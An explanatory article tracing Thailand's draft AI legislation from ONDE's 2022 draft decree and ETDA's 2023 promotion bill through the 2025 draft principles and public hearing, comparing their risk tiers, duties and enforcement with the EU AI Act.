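# Thailand's draft AI laws, 2022–2026

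## Background and the 2022 draft decree on AI businesses

Thailand has been trying to write a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2022, and two government agencies have so far published four texts towards it. The first was a draft Royal Decree on businesses that use AI, dated 18 October 2022 in *Published Draft Royal Decree on Business Operations that Use Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation. A bill to promote AI innovation came in 2023. Officials presented draft principles for a single law on 2 May 2025, after what Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes as a two-year lull. The fourth text, a full draft Act, appeared on 9 July 2026 and was open for comment until 14 August, according to Rajah & Tann's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026). As far as published accounts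 show, none of the four is in force.

The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE) produced the 2022 draft decree, and the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) produced the other three texts. Both agencies belong to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (MDES).

Parliament must pass an Act before the monarch signs it. A Royal Decree is subordinate law that the ministry issues under a power granted by an existing Act, with the monarch's endorsement. *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand* (Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, 2025), a comparison of Thai and European AI law, calls the decree route straightforward and prompt. A decree is faster to make than an Act, but it cannot go beyond what its parent Act allows, and parliament cannot vote on it or amend it. Ministries can also issue announcements, which fill in the details of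 existing laws.

The Thai drafters modelled the 2022 draft on the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans systems classed as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring (rating people on their conduct or character). High-risk systems, defined in Article 6 and Annex III, may go on the market but carry heavy duties; examples are AI in critical infrastructure, law enforcement and credit scoring. Limited-risk systems carry only transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters carry almost none. The EU Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In October 2022 it was still a proposal, published by the European Commission in April 2021, so the Thai drafters were working from the proposal and not from the final law with which critics later compared their draft.

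On 26 July 2022 the Cabinet approved a national AI plan for 2022–2027. The goals under its first strategy, on ethics and regulation, are at least one AI regulation, whether strict or lenient, and at least 600,000 people who understand AI and the law around it. The plan's other goals are mostly economic, including 30,000 trained specialists and 100 AI innovations earning 48 billion baht or more. In *การเดินหน้ากฎหมายปัญญาประดิษฐ์ของไทย*, ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ (2025) of the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a non-profit policy institute, interpret the plan as a change of direction. They cite a resolution from the first meeting of the national AI committee that AI law should develop with care and without obstructing the technology. ONDE had begun work on its decree, a European-style control measure, in April 2022, three months before the Cabinet approved this growth-focused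 plan.

### Why the scholars chose a decree

ONDE worked with Chula Unisearch, the academic service centre of Chulalongkorn University, and with scholars from the university's Faculty of Law. Seven workshops led up to a public hearing on 18 and 19 October 2022. If Digital Policy Alert's date is correct, ONDE published the text on the day the hearing opened, so anyone who had missed the workshops may have been unfamiliar with it.

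The draft decree's legal basis was the Electronic Transactions Act B.E. 2544 (2001), which empowers the government to issue decrees on electronic business. *Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, 2024) gives the fullest argument for using the Act. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, who both teach law at Chulalongkorn, adapted the article from a 2022 project for ONDE.

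They begin by sorting rules along two axes, separating rules that prevent harm from rules that deal with it afterwards, and rules for everyone from rules for one industry. Thai law already had general rules that apply after the event, such as tort and computer crime law. It also had industry rules, both preventive (standard terms for health insurance contracts) and remedial (traffic offences). For some uses of AI they want more industry rules, written by the land transport department for self-driving vehicles, the civil aviation authority for drones, and the police or Bangkok's city administration for facial recognition. They found that Thai law lacked a general preventive rule, a minimum standard for AI in every industry on which each sectoral regulator could build.

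The two scholars argue that an Act is unnecessary for that limited purpose. They cite two 2022 decrees under the same parent Act, one on digital platforms and one on digital identity services. ETDA's *Royal Decree on the Operation of Digital Platform Service Businesses* (2022), the official translation of the platform decree, is dated 22 December 2022. The government was therefore using such decrees within two months of the AI hearing. The scholars say ETDA's 2023 bill needed an Act because it also dealt with test centres, data sharing and contracts.

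They also argue for acting early, citing David Collingridge's 1980 argument that a new technology is easy to change before its effects are known and hard to change afterwards. Their example is the internet, whose designers left the network unsecured so that it could grow fast, and whose users have lived with fraud and attacks ever since. They propose assessing risks early and continuing to monitor them, and stress that the foreign frameworks they reviewed use risk assessment rather than licences.

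The draft decree is slightly at odds with that last point. Its high-risk tier would have required businesses to register before offering a service, with criminal liability for those that did not. Registration is milder than licensing because it need not involve anyone's discretion, but it is still a condition of entry. One of the two precedents, the decree on digital identity, does require a licence.

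### What the draft would have required

The draft decree defined AI broadly. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation* (2023), an AI system meant a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that humans set. This is close to the wording the OECD adopted in 2019. The draft also listed machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based methods, statistics, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation, the same techniques as in the first annex of the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The list covers a great deal of ordinary statistical software. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang would not object to this breadth, since they hold that the technique inside a system is irrelevant to whether the law should treat it as AI. In practice, the risk tiers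 rather than the definition would have determined who had obligations.

The top tier was a set of prohibitions, and the English summaries differ on one of them. Tilleke & Gibbins and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* both list subliminal manipulation, social scoring and real-time remote biometric identification in public places. Tilleke & Gibbins also lists AI that accesses "sensitive personal information like age or disabilities", and Norton Rose Fulbright adds AI that processes sensitive attributes. *Thailand*, an update on the country's AI proposals by the Baker McKenzie lawyers Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, instead describes a ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, giving children and disability as examples.

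The draft probably banned AI that exploits the young or the disabled, rather than all AI that handles data about age or disability. The Commission's proposal prohibited AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability, which would explain why those two attributes, and not religion or health, appear in the Tilleke & Gibbins version. A ban on handling such data would have covered much of the software in any hospital or insurance company, which a ban on exploitation would hardly have affected. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow also report that the prohibitions had exceptions "in limited cases", and ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ note that the draft gave a state agency the power to name further types of banned AI.

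Article 8 set up the high-risk tier, which covered services listed in Annex C whose AI could lead to unfair discrimination or affect a person's rights and liberties. Examples in the summaries are critical infrastructure, medical devices, self-driving vehicles, and AI for surveillance or face recognition. The limited-risk tier below it set transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and AI that impersonates people. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler also list biometric identification under the transparency duties, so biometrics seems to have appeared in all three tiers, with stricter or lighter rules depending on the use. The draft had no minimal-risk tier, and services outside the three tiers had no duties.

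A provider (the business that supplies an AI system) would have had to register a high-risk system with the competent authority, which would then issue a mark of compliance. The provider would also have had to maintain "appropriate measures" for as long as it offered the service, and to correct the system if those measures fell short. The measures covered risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, guidance for deployers (businesses using the system in their own work), human oversight and monitoring. A provider could design them itself or adopt them from an outside document.

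Sources disagree on whether the provider of a high-risk system also had to prove that the system met the standard before selling it. European law calls this a conformity assessment, in which the provider, or in some cases an outside body, checks the system against each legal requirement before it goes on the market. Tilleke & Gibbins report that the Thai draft required one for high-risk AI. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler say there was no such duty, nor any duty to draw up a declaration of conformity. Timrat, Asavathongkul and Wijitvongtong (2025), in *Technology M&A 2025*, mention only registration and risk management at this tier. The confusion may come from a heading in the decree that Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand AI law movement* gives as "Monitoring and Assessment of Compliance", which fits supervision by an authority at least as well as a test before sale. Netipatalachoochote and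 Pailler's account deserves more weight because they went through the draft duty by duty, while the line in Tilleke & Gibbins belongs to a general sketch of how risk-based regulation works. The detailed criteria were left to later sub-regulations, which might have added a test.

The decree would have required foreign providers serving users in Thailand to appoint a local representative and register, even if their service was free, so it would have covered free chatbots. It would have exempted AI supervised by sectoral regulators such as the Bank of Thailand or the Securities and Exchange Commission, provided their rules guaranteed transparency and fairness to at least the decree's standard. This condition made the scholars' minimum standard a legal test, although it is unclear from the published summaries who would have judged whether a regulator's rules met it.

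The penalties Buranatrevedhya and Saekow list are administrative fines, suspension of the service and orders to pay compensation. Running a business without registration carried criminal liability under the parent Act.

### Measured against the EU Act

Netipatalachoochote and Pailler accept that the decree closely follows the European design, but they criticize how little it requires of each party once a system counts as high-risk. The table shows their comparison.

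| Matter | EU AI Act | 2022 draft decree |
|---|---|---|
| Provider who thinks a listed system is not high-risk | Must assess it, document the reasons and register | No duty |
| Requirements for a high-risk system | A separate provision for each | "Appropriate measures", with no set method of assessment |
| Proof before sale | Conformity assessment, declaration of conformity, CE mark, registration | Registration; the provider need not display the mark of compliance |
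| Quality management system; accessibility | Both compulsory | Neither compulsory |
| Deployers | Seven duties: follow the instructions, use relevant input data, keep logs, cooperate with authorities, assign human oversight, monitor and report risks, assess the impact on fundamental rights | Three duties: monitor as the provider instructs, report national risks, store logs |
| Importers | Seven duties, including checking the provider's paperwork and keeping non-compliant systems off the market | Two duties, the same as for distributors: ensure registration and compliance, correct failures |
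| Anyone who rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or gives it a high-risk purpose | Becomes its provider in law | No rule |

For an ordinary company, the comparison is closer to four Thai deployer duties against six European ones than to three against seven. The count of three omits the Thai draft's requirement that deployers share responsibility for "appropriate measures" within their control. The seven European duties include an impact assessment that binds only public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance.

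Timing explains some of the remaining differences between the Thai draft and the EU Act. The European Parliament added the fundamental rights impact assessment during the legislative process, and the institutions reached provisional agreement only in December 2023, so ONDE's drafters could not have copied it from the 2021 proposal. That proposal gave deployers, whom it called users, fewer duties than the final law. They had to follow the instructions, use relevant data, monitor and report, and keep logs. The Thai list is similar. But the Commission's text included conformity assessment, the declaration of conformity, the CE mark and the quality management system from the start, so their absence from the Thai draft looks deliberate.

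Some of the gaps would have mattered in practice. If a company buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to screen job applicants, the EU Act makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the obligations of that role. The Thai draft had no such rule, and the original supplier could fairly say that it never sold a hiring tool. European law also requires a deployer to report a risk to fundamental rights when it sees the system treating one group of customers badly, even if it has followed the instructions exactly. The Thai duty concerned national risks, and it is hard to see how a few hundred unfair refusals would have counted.

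Netipatalachoochote and Pailler conclude from this that Thailand put business first and left fundamental rights under-protected. They attribute the difference to the preparatory work. The EU's agency for fundamental rights interviewed 91 experts on how AI affects those rights, whereas no Thai body had a mandate to study the question. This part of their case is weaker than the comparison of duties, because the business-focused studies they cite relate mostly to ETDA and its promotion bill rather than to ONDE's decree. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, who wrote from within the ONDE project, list privacy and surveillance, biased decisions and the shrinking role of human judgment as their main concerns. The drafters considered rights but wrote few mechanisms to protect them.

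There is a serious case for going no further than the decree. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ classify it as the strict option. They warn that a European-style law, if too severe, could hold back Thai developers and leave the country dependent on foreign AI, especially as digital rules multiply and overlap. They would still limit high-risk uses and set requirements industry by industry. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler concede that each extra assessment and registration costs providers money. If the decree was meant only as a minimum, its lack of detail is not a defect, because regulators who know their industries were to supply the rest.

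That defence holds for banks, which have an attentive regulator. It is much weaker for hiring or private surveillance, where there is no obvious sectoral regulator to add to the minimum, which would therefore have been the whole of the law. Vague duties can also be expensive. A business that must keep "appropriate measures", risks suspension and has no method for showing that it has complied may well spend more on lawyers than one with a checklist. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler make a similar point, arguing that clearer roles would help companies comply.

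Much therefore depended on who would settle the details the draft left open. The Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand worried that the final decree would depart from the scholars' draft to suit the ministry. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler report this worry, but their footnote for it leads to an article about overloaded trucks, so the association's own words are hard to trace. The worry is still plausible. Because parliament would not vote on the decree, nobody outside the government could have stopped the ministry from rewriting the text after the hearing, and officials would have kept the power to name banned systems afterwards. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler suggest supplementary announcements to spell out the missing duties, which would have let officials write even more of the law.

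The ministry never indicated what it would do. In 2025, more than two years after the hearing, Timrat and colleagues wrote that the decree's final form was still undetermined.

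## ETDA's 2023 bill to promote AI and the pause that followed

Within months of ONDE's hearing, ETDA published a bill with a different purpose. The draft Act on the Promotion and Support of AI Innovations in Thailand would have offered businesses advice, test facilities and data, while placing few obligations on most of them. Published accounts give no official reason for one ministry preparing two AI laws, but the national AI plan may explain why it did. ONDE's decree served the plan's first strategy, which calls for regulation. ETDA's bill mostly served the fifth, which Netipatalachoochote and Pailler reproduce. That strategy calls for sandboxes (supervised settings in which a company may test a system under relaxed rules) and sets a target of 600 public and private organisations using AI.

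ETDA worked on the bill with the law firm Baker McKenzie and Thammasat University's Faculty of Law. The project also produced two draft notifications, one on the sandbox and one on risk assessment. These subordinate rules would have filled in the Act's details. Much of the English-language information about the bill comes from Baker McKenzie lawyers, including Buranatrevedhya and Saekow in one account and Timrat and colleagues in another. They are well placed to know the text, but their firm helped write it, and neither account criticises it.

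Sources disagree about when the first hearing took place. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler date the two hearings to 11 April 2022 and 10 August 2023, but 2022 is almost certainly a mistake for 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act*, ETDA published the draft on 30 March 2023 and took comments until 13 April, a period that includes 11 April. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow also place the first version in early 2023, with an updated one in the middle of the year. The August date fits the other evidence, since BSA, a trade association of software companies, sent ETDA its comments on the bill and the risk-assessment notification on 18 August 2023.

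ETDA chose an Act, which could give it powers that a decree could not. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the bill would let ETDA waive certain laws and regulations for a sandbox test when it thought this necessary. But neither notification could take effect until parliament passed the Act, so any delay to the bill also delayed the sandbox.

### What the bill offered

Registration with ETDA was voluntary. Timrat and colleagues list three benefits for companies that registered: entry to the sandbox, databases for training AI, and an advisory service called the AI Clinic. Under ONDE's decree, by contrast, an unregistered provider of a high-risk system faced criminal liability.

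The clinic was probably the weakest of the three attractions, because ETDA was already running one. In November 2022 it set up the AI Governance Clinic (AIGC), later renamed a "Center", with the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center and the National Science and Technology Development Agency. The Thaiger's *Thailand gears up for stricter AI regulations, eyeing legal framework* describes its job as assessing risk levels, making recommendations and overseeing AI projects. The bill's AI Clinic was probably the same service. If so, the Act would have given it a legal footing but given companies little new.

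The sandbox, which the bill called an AI Innovation Testing Center, was a more substantial offer. Operators could test a system there in controlled conditions and ask for the regulator's recommendations. According to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler, the separate notification set the procedure for entrepreneurs to enter. Registration was evidently one condition of entry, but the published summaries do not give the others, nor how long a test could last or who would pay if it hurt someone. It is also unclear whose laws ETDA could have waived. A start-up testing diagnostic software needs relief from the Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules, so a waiver limited to ETDA's own rules would have been of little use to it.

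The bill would have given ETDA the main duty on data, which was to promote and assist data sharing by government bodies and private companies. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the agency would also have issued guidelines and methods for exchanging or selling data. None of the summaries mentions a requirement for anyone to share data, so a small Thai developer without its own data would have depended on how much other organisations chose to release.

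Under the bill, ETDA would also set AI standards, certify products against them and issue a logo that buyers could recognise. Timrat and colleagues give two examples of the standards for algorithms: human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety. These are the first two of the seven principles in the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, so this bill drew on Europe too, apparently on its voluntary ethics work. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler write that the bill mandated standards, although a certification logo makes most sense if some products can be sold without it.

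The rules on contracts seem to have been firmer. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow describe minimum contract contents that had to be disclosed to the public, for transparency and to prevent unfairly discriminatory clauses. In a later summary, Norton Rose Fulbright instead mentions templates that would lower the cost of doing deals for early-stage projects. The bill may have contained both the templates, which help start-ups that cannot afford a lawyer, and the required minimum, which protects their customers. Timrat and colleagues also mention confidentiality protection for AI system data, which would have mattered to any company showing an unreleased product to a regulator.

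### The powers it kept in reserve

Although its title was about promoting AI, the bill would have let regulators list AI systems that companies could operate only under strict supervision. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow say the list could also have applied to operators abroad who served users in Thailand, with some additional obligations. The list was effectively a high-risk tier, though the bill did not call it one. ONDE's drafters put their high-risk services in an annex that anyone could read and dispute at the hearing, but ETDA left its list to be written later, so a company reading the bill in 2023 could not have known whether its systems would be included.

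The risk-assessment notification was softer. Regulators could have prescribed criteria and methods for assessing an AI system's risks, based on ethical principles, and certain businesses would have used them as guidance. BSA gives its full title as a "Guideline for Setting Criteria and Risk Assessment Methods", which suggests it was partly addressed to the regulators who would write the criteria.

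The bill would also have let ETDA order a provider to correct a service that fell below the necessary quality. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow do not say how the bill defined that quality or whether the power applied only to registered companies. If it applied to all providers, the clause would have made ETDA a general regulator of AI services, with a vaguer test than ONDE's "appropriate measures".

Netipatalachoochote and Pailler report a compensation fund for damage that AI causes, as do Timrat and colleagues. Such a fund could help people harmed by an AI system who cannot show who was at fault, which ordinary tort claims usually require. The summaries do not make clear whether registered companies or taxpayers would have paid for it. Charging registered companies would have given developers a reason not to register, while using tax money would have made the public cover private developers'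 mistakes.

### One company under both drafts

Norton Rose Fulbright thought that the two laws, if enforced consistently, should together produce secure, fair and standardised AI services. This was plausible for many companies. A start-up that forecasts crop prices, for example, would have had no duties under the decree and could have used the bill's benefits. But the two drafts conflicted in their rules for high-risk systems.

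| Matter | 2022 draft decree | 2023 promotion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory for high-risk services | Voluntary, in return for benefits |
| Which systems face extra duties | Those in an annex to the decree | Those that regulators later put on a list |
| Managing risk | "Appropriate measures", compulsory for high-risk systems | Criteria and methods issued as guidance |
| Foreign suppliers | Register and appoint a local representative | Additional duties if their system is on the list |
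| Harm to a customer | Order to pay compensation | Compensation fund |
| Falling short | Fines or suspension | Corrective order from ETDA |

A Singaporean company selling X-ray-reading software to Thai hospitals, for example, would have had to register and appoint a representative in Thailand, because medical devices were among the decree's high-risk examples. To use ETDA's sandbox, it would have had to register again under a different law. Some of the overlap was manageable, since the decree let providers adopt risk measures from an outside document, and they could have used ETDA's assessment method.

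The sandbox was harder to reconcile with the decree. If the company wanted to test its software on real patients, the test might have counted as a service under the decree and required registration first, the kind of requirement a sandbox is meant to remove. ETDA could perhaps have waived the decree, since its power would have come from an Act, but the summaries of the two drafts mention no rule for coordinating them. The software might also have been in ONDE's annex but not on ETDA's list, leaving the company with two official views of how dangerous it was.

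### Why the work stopped

Published accounts show no progress on the bill after its second hearing in August 2023. In spring 2024, shortly after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act, The Thaiger reported that Putchapong Nodthaisong, secretary-general of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission, still wanted penalties for violations of AI ethics. A subcommittee was due to discuss the drafting by the end of May, and ETDA was still presenting its bill as a law in development.

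Two Baker McKenzie lawyers quoted in the same article were more cautious. Pattaraphan Paiboon said comprehensive regulation might be premature while Thai businesses were only starting to use AI, though she noted the government's roadmap required an AI law by 2027. Dhiraphol Suwanprateep wanted the state to focus on promotion, as Shenzhen had done in China, and to begin with generative AI if it had to regulate anything. Their firm had helped ETDA write a promotion law, so their preference for promotion is not surprising. Beginning with generative AI was a real alternative because both Thai drafts covered AI in general.

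By November the official position had changed. In *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush*, Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA's AI Governance Center, told Yoo (2024) that a framework law was "four or five years" away, although Thailand had been close to adopting one just months earlier. He cited the benefits of generative AI as a reason and said tools such as ChatGPT had changed the global discussion. The shift also followed a rush of data-centre plans from companies such as Microsoft and Huawei. Sak argued that Singapore lacked the land and energy for more data centres and that Thailand was "a perfect location". He described the new government as very positive about foreign technology investment.

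The generative AI explanation does not fit the dates well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before ETDA published the first version of its bill, so the agency already knew about the technology when it held both hearings. Investment fits the timing better, but it is an odd reason to shelve these drafts, because they regulated AI services and would have placed few if any duties on a company renting out servers. Officials may have feared the signal that an early, European-style law would send to investors who also sell AI.

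ETDA gave a different account when it resumed work. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it said at its session on 2 May 2025 that the earlier drafts followed the EU's framework and needed rethinking because Thailand's law and technology had changed. That description fits ONDE's decree better than ETDA's own bill. The bill's sandbox, standards and list of closely supervised systems had counterparts in the EU Act, but its data-sharing scheme and compensation fund did not.

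ETDA resumed drafting within six months, sooner than Sak had predicted, but he may still be right about when the law will be enacted. In March 2026, Baker McKenzie (2026) expected the law to take another two to three years, which would mean enactment in 2028 or 2029, about when Sak had said.

### Guidelines and sector rules in the meantime

ETDA went ahead with the parts of its programme that needed no Act. The AIGC published a governance guideline for executives, a study of AI standards and a report on AI governance in e-business. ETDA added a guideline on generative AI for organisations, intended to help developers avoid hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and infringements of intellectual property. By late 2024 Sak could also cite guidelines on procuring AI, planning its adoption and redesigning jobs around it. None of these documents is binding, so a company faces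 no penalty merely for ignoring them.

Financial regulators had more leverage because they already supervised the companies they advised. The Securities and Exchange Commission published a framework for AI and machine learning in the capital market in 2023. The Bank of Thailand and the Office of Insurance Commission held hearings on their own guidelines in 2025, and both have since issued them.

In the published accounts, the Bank's June 2025 draft is the most detailed of these texts. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines For Financial Service Providers* (2025) reports that it applied to banks, other financial institutions and payment providers. It defined AI to include machine learning, generative AI and AI agents, but not rule-based automation such as software that matches conditions. ONDE's broad definition would have covered much of that automation. Boards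 and executives needed defined responsibilities for AI risk. When AI helped to approve a loan or open an account, a human had to help oversee the decision. Firms were to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI system and give them a way to switch it off or bypass it. Firms were also asked to check their training data, test models before and after deployment, make results explainable and guard against attacks on the models.

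The Bank issued the final version on 12 September 2025 as a "policy direction". Baker McKenzie says that it resembles a guideline in form but that the Bank expects supervised firms to follow it. The effect is close to what ONDE's scholars had hoped sectoral regulators would achieve, but without a general minimum standard across sectors.

Some other bodies have gone further and imposed direct duties. In 2025, the Civil Court issued a binding directive requiring lawyers and parties to label any filing prepared wholly or partly with AI and to vouch for its accuracy. On 18 July 2025, the Office of the Consumer Protection Board issued a notification requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated content. These narrow disclosure rules came quickly because each body already had the power to issue them.

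Hiring still has no such rules. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants is subject only to general law, such as the rules on personal data, and some voluntary guidelines. By June 2025 Sak had come to support legislation. He told Leesa-nguansuk (2025), in *An intelligent approach to AI governance*, that enforcement had so far relied on soft law and that Thailand needed an AI law to deal efficiently with the technology's effects.

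## The 2025 principles, the public hearing and the data protection law

ETDA returned to drafting in May 2025 with a set of principles describing what a law should do, which lawyers could later turn into a bill. It said it did so because the earlier, EU-style drafts no longer suited Thailand. Global Law Experts' *AI*, a summary for lawyers, adds that critics had found the 2022 and 2023 texts too broad and too burdensome. ETDA looked for gaps in Thai law and compared how other countries had dealt with AI. Tilleke & Gibbins reports that the resulting principles had five parts: risk, support for innovation, general legal principles, the regulator and enforcement.

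The principles departed from EU law less than ETDA's explanation implied. They dropped the European practice of listing banned and high-risk systems in the law itself, but their sandbox, copyright exception and right to an explanation all have close counterparts in EU law.

### Lists left to the regulators

Under the principles, sectoral regulators and a central enforcement agency would list prohibited and high-risk AI systems in subordinate legislation rather than in the Act itself, because ETDA believed that each industry's regulator understands its risks best. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, AI would be prohibited if nobody can mitigate its harm, and using it might be a crime. AI would be high-risk if it may affect fundamental rights or public safety, but it would stay legal under strict duties.

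This arrangement fixed a weakness in ONDE's decree, which would have left hiring and private surveillance with minimal rules. The central agency would cover any field without a regulator, so it could list recruitment software itself. It would also coordinate the regulators, though published summaries describe no procedure for settling disagreements between them. If the health authorities listed a chatbot that gives medical advice and the insurance regulator did not, the same product could be subject to heavy duties in a clinic but none at an insurer.

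Wisit Wisitsora-at, permanent secretary of MDES, told the Bangkok Post that all AI developers and service providers would operate under the same rules. The Phuket News reprinted the story as *New AI law wins government support* (2025). As with ETDA's 2023 bill, companies would have to wait for a list to learn whether they had any high-risk duties, though those duties might be the same for everyone.

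### What providers and deployers would owe

A provider of high-risk AI would need a risk management system. ETDA's examples were ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Failing to meet the standard would not alone break the law, but if the failure led to harm, the provider could be liable for a wrongful act, the Thai equivalent of a tort.

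Suppose a company sells hospitals software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the company has no process for catching the software's errors. It has committed no violation as long as the rankings are right. If the software puts a heart attack patient at the back of the queue, the patient's family can cite the missing process as evidence of carelessness.

This spares small developers from fines over paperwork, but it may leave victims with more to prove. Section 422 of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code presumes fault when someone breaches a law meant to protect others. If failing to meet the standard doesn't count as a breach, the presumption may not apply, and the family would have to show that the company was careless. ETDA described the duty of care as a guide for judges and government agencies, so its effect would have depended heavily on how strictly they read it.

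Providers of high-risk AI would also have had to report serious incidents, and those based abroad would have had to appoint a legal representative in Thailand and notify the enforcement agency. Deployers would have had to keep a human overseeing the system, store logs, check the quality of input data and cooperate with investigations. They could have been liable if they used the system with less care than a professional should.

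Accounts of the deployer's duty to inform people differ. Tilleke & Gibbins says deployers would have to notify anyone whose rights or interests the system may affect, while the Bangkok Post says they would have to tell people that AI caused the damage they suffered. Under the first reading, a job applicant would learn about the software before being rejected, but only afterwards under the second. The first seems more likely, because the principles also proposed a general right to know when AI is in use.

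### Contracts and decisions made with AI

The principle that Tilleke & Gibbins calls "nondiscrimination" concerns the legal effect of what AI produces, not unfair treatment of people. Nobody could deny legal effect to a contract or an administrative decision, such as a refusal of benefits, merely because AI produced it, unless a specific provision allowed this.

The principles also treated AI as a human tool. They would attribute every act of an AI system to a person, and a developer or user could not escape responsibility just by calling the act unpredictable. The one exception applied if a person could not reasonably have foreseen what the system did and the other party knew, or could have known, this. For example, if an airline's AI sales agent offered seats to London for 90 baht, a buyer who bought forty of them could hardly claim to have thought the price was genuine, and the airline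 could refuse to honour the sale. A buyer who got a 20% discount could probably keep the ticket. The rule is close to one in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024.

People affected by AI decisions would gain rights to notice, an explanation and an appeal, possibly to a human. Norton Rose Fulbright says these rights would cover anyone subject to an AI-driven decision, while Global Law Experts ties them to high-risk systems. Tilleke & Gibbins says that ETDA was still considering the rights and might limit them to high-risk AI. That limit would have made the regulators' lists even more important, because a person refused something by an unlisted system would have had no right to an explanation.

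The Bangkok Post reports that companies would have to label content they produce with generative AI. According to Global Law Experts, ETDA was also exploring criminal penalties for misuse such as deepfakes and false election material.

### Room to experiment

Companies would test in a sandbox under an agreement with the responsible government agency. A participant acting in good faith would face no penalty if the experiment caused harm, but it would still owe damages to anyone it injured. The EU's AI Act treats sandbox participants in much the same way. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* cites self-driving vehicles as a reason for the new law. The Transport Ministry's existing rules do not accommodate them, and the law would let agencies write suitable rules and let companies test in controlled settings.

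The principles would also have created a copyright exception letting developers copy online works for text and data mining, in which software analyses large collections for patterns. Training a model usually involves such copying. Norton Rose Fulbright compares the exception to the EU AI Act, but the EU's exception is in its 2019 copyright directive.

According to Copyright Alliance's *Public Consultation on (Draft) Principles of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a submission from a US group that represents copyright owners, a developer would need lawful access to the work to use the exception. A commercial developer could not use it if the owner had expressly reserved the rights or if a licence for mining was available. The licence condition goes further than the directive, which lets owners stop commercial mining only by reserving their rights.

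The Alliance still wanted ETDA to drop the exception. It argued that copyright law requires users to ask permission first, that making owners opt out breaches the Berne Convention's ban on formalities, and that there is no evidence of a problem with licensing. It also warned that the exception would severely damage the licensing market, which seems inconsistent with the condition that the exception does not apply wherever a licence exists. Its practical objection is stronger. A novelist can reserve the rights on an official website, but a pirated copy elsewhere won't include that reservation, and developers cannot easily remove a book from a model they have already trained on it.

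BSA, the software industry group, asked ETDA to include a text and data mining exception. Its members now include OpenAI and Microsoft, so the two lobbies represented opposing interests in the same transaction.

### Who would enforce the law

ETDA planned a series of increasingly severe measures. The enforcement agency and the sectoral regulator would first jointly order a provider or deployer to stop supplying or using prohibited or high-risk AI. If the company ignored the order and ran its service on a digital platform, such as an app store, officials could order the platform to remove or block it. If the service ran elsewhere, or the platform refused, the regulators could work with MDES to order internet service providers to block access within Thailand. When prohibited AI was part of a physical product, officials could enter premises and seize the goods.

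It is unclear what would have justified the first order against a high-risk system, since failing to meet a standard was not automatically a violation. Global Law Experts describes orders against prohibited AI and "misused" high-risk AI, which suggests that officials would have needed to find actual wrongdoing. It also says that ETDA was still consulting on blocking by internet providers and had not settled the penalties, for which the options included fines and the loss of innovation support.

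ETDA proposed that its own governance centre, the AIGC, oversee the law, rather than a new regulator. According to The Thaiger, two new committees would set policy and monitor risks. Tilleke & Gibbins lists mostly advisory tasks for the centre, such as research, guidance for organisations, support for sandboxes and statistics on AI readiness. The centre may be reluctant to order companies to stop using AI when its job is to help them adopt it.

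The centre has since moved further towards giving advice. At an event on 29 June 2026, ETDA's chief executive, Chaichana Mitrpant, announced that the centre would become the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC), according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. It is to develop governance tools and training suited to Thailand and share them across Southeast Asia. ETDA had already used the new name in an account of a UNESCO forum in June 2025, where the prime minister and UNESCO's director-general agreed to make the AIGPC a regional partner.

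Tanaset reports in *Governance Meets Reality* that ETDA now wants UNESCO to recognise the centre formally by early 2028. During the week of the name change, it released 12 toolkits for ethical impact assessment and ran an exercise that tested the banking sector against attacks on AI. At the same event, ETDA proposed making its governance guideline mandatory for state agencies. The government can do this without waiting for parliament, but the guideline would not bind private companies.

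### The hearing

Sources disagree about when the public hearing ended. Digital Policy Alert lists it as running from 9 May to 23 June 2025, while MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025), Tilleke & Gibbins and the Bangkok Post give a deadline of 9 June. ETDA probably extended the deadline, since an app industry group dated its submission 18 June and the Copyright Alliance dated its own 23 June.

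The Thaiger reports feedback from 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, which supported the balance between prohibiting harmful uses and promoting innovation. The count and summary probably come from ETDA, whose adviser Sak is the article's main official source, so they may reflect the agency's own view of how its proposal was received.

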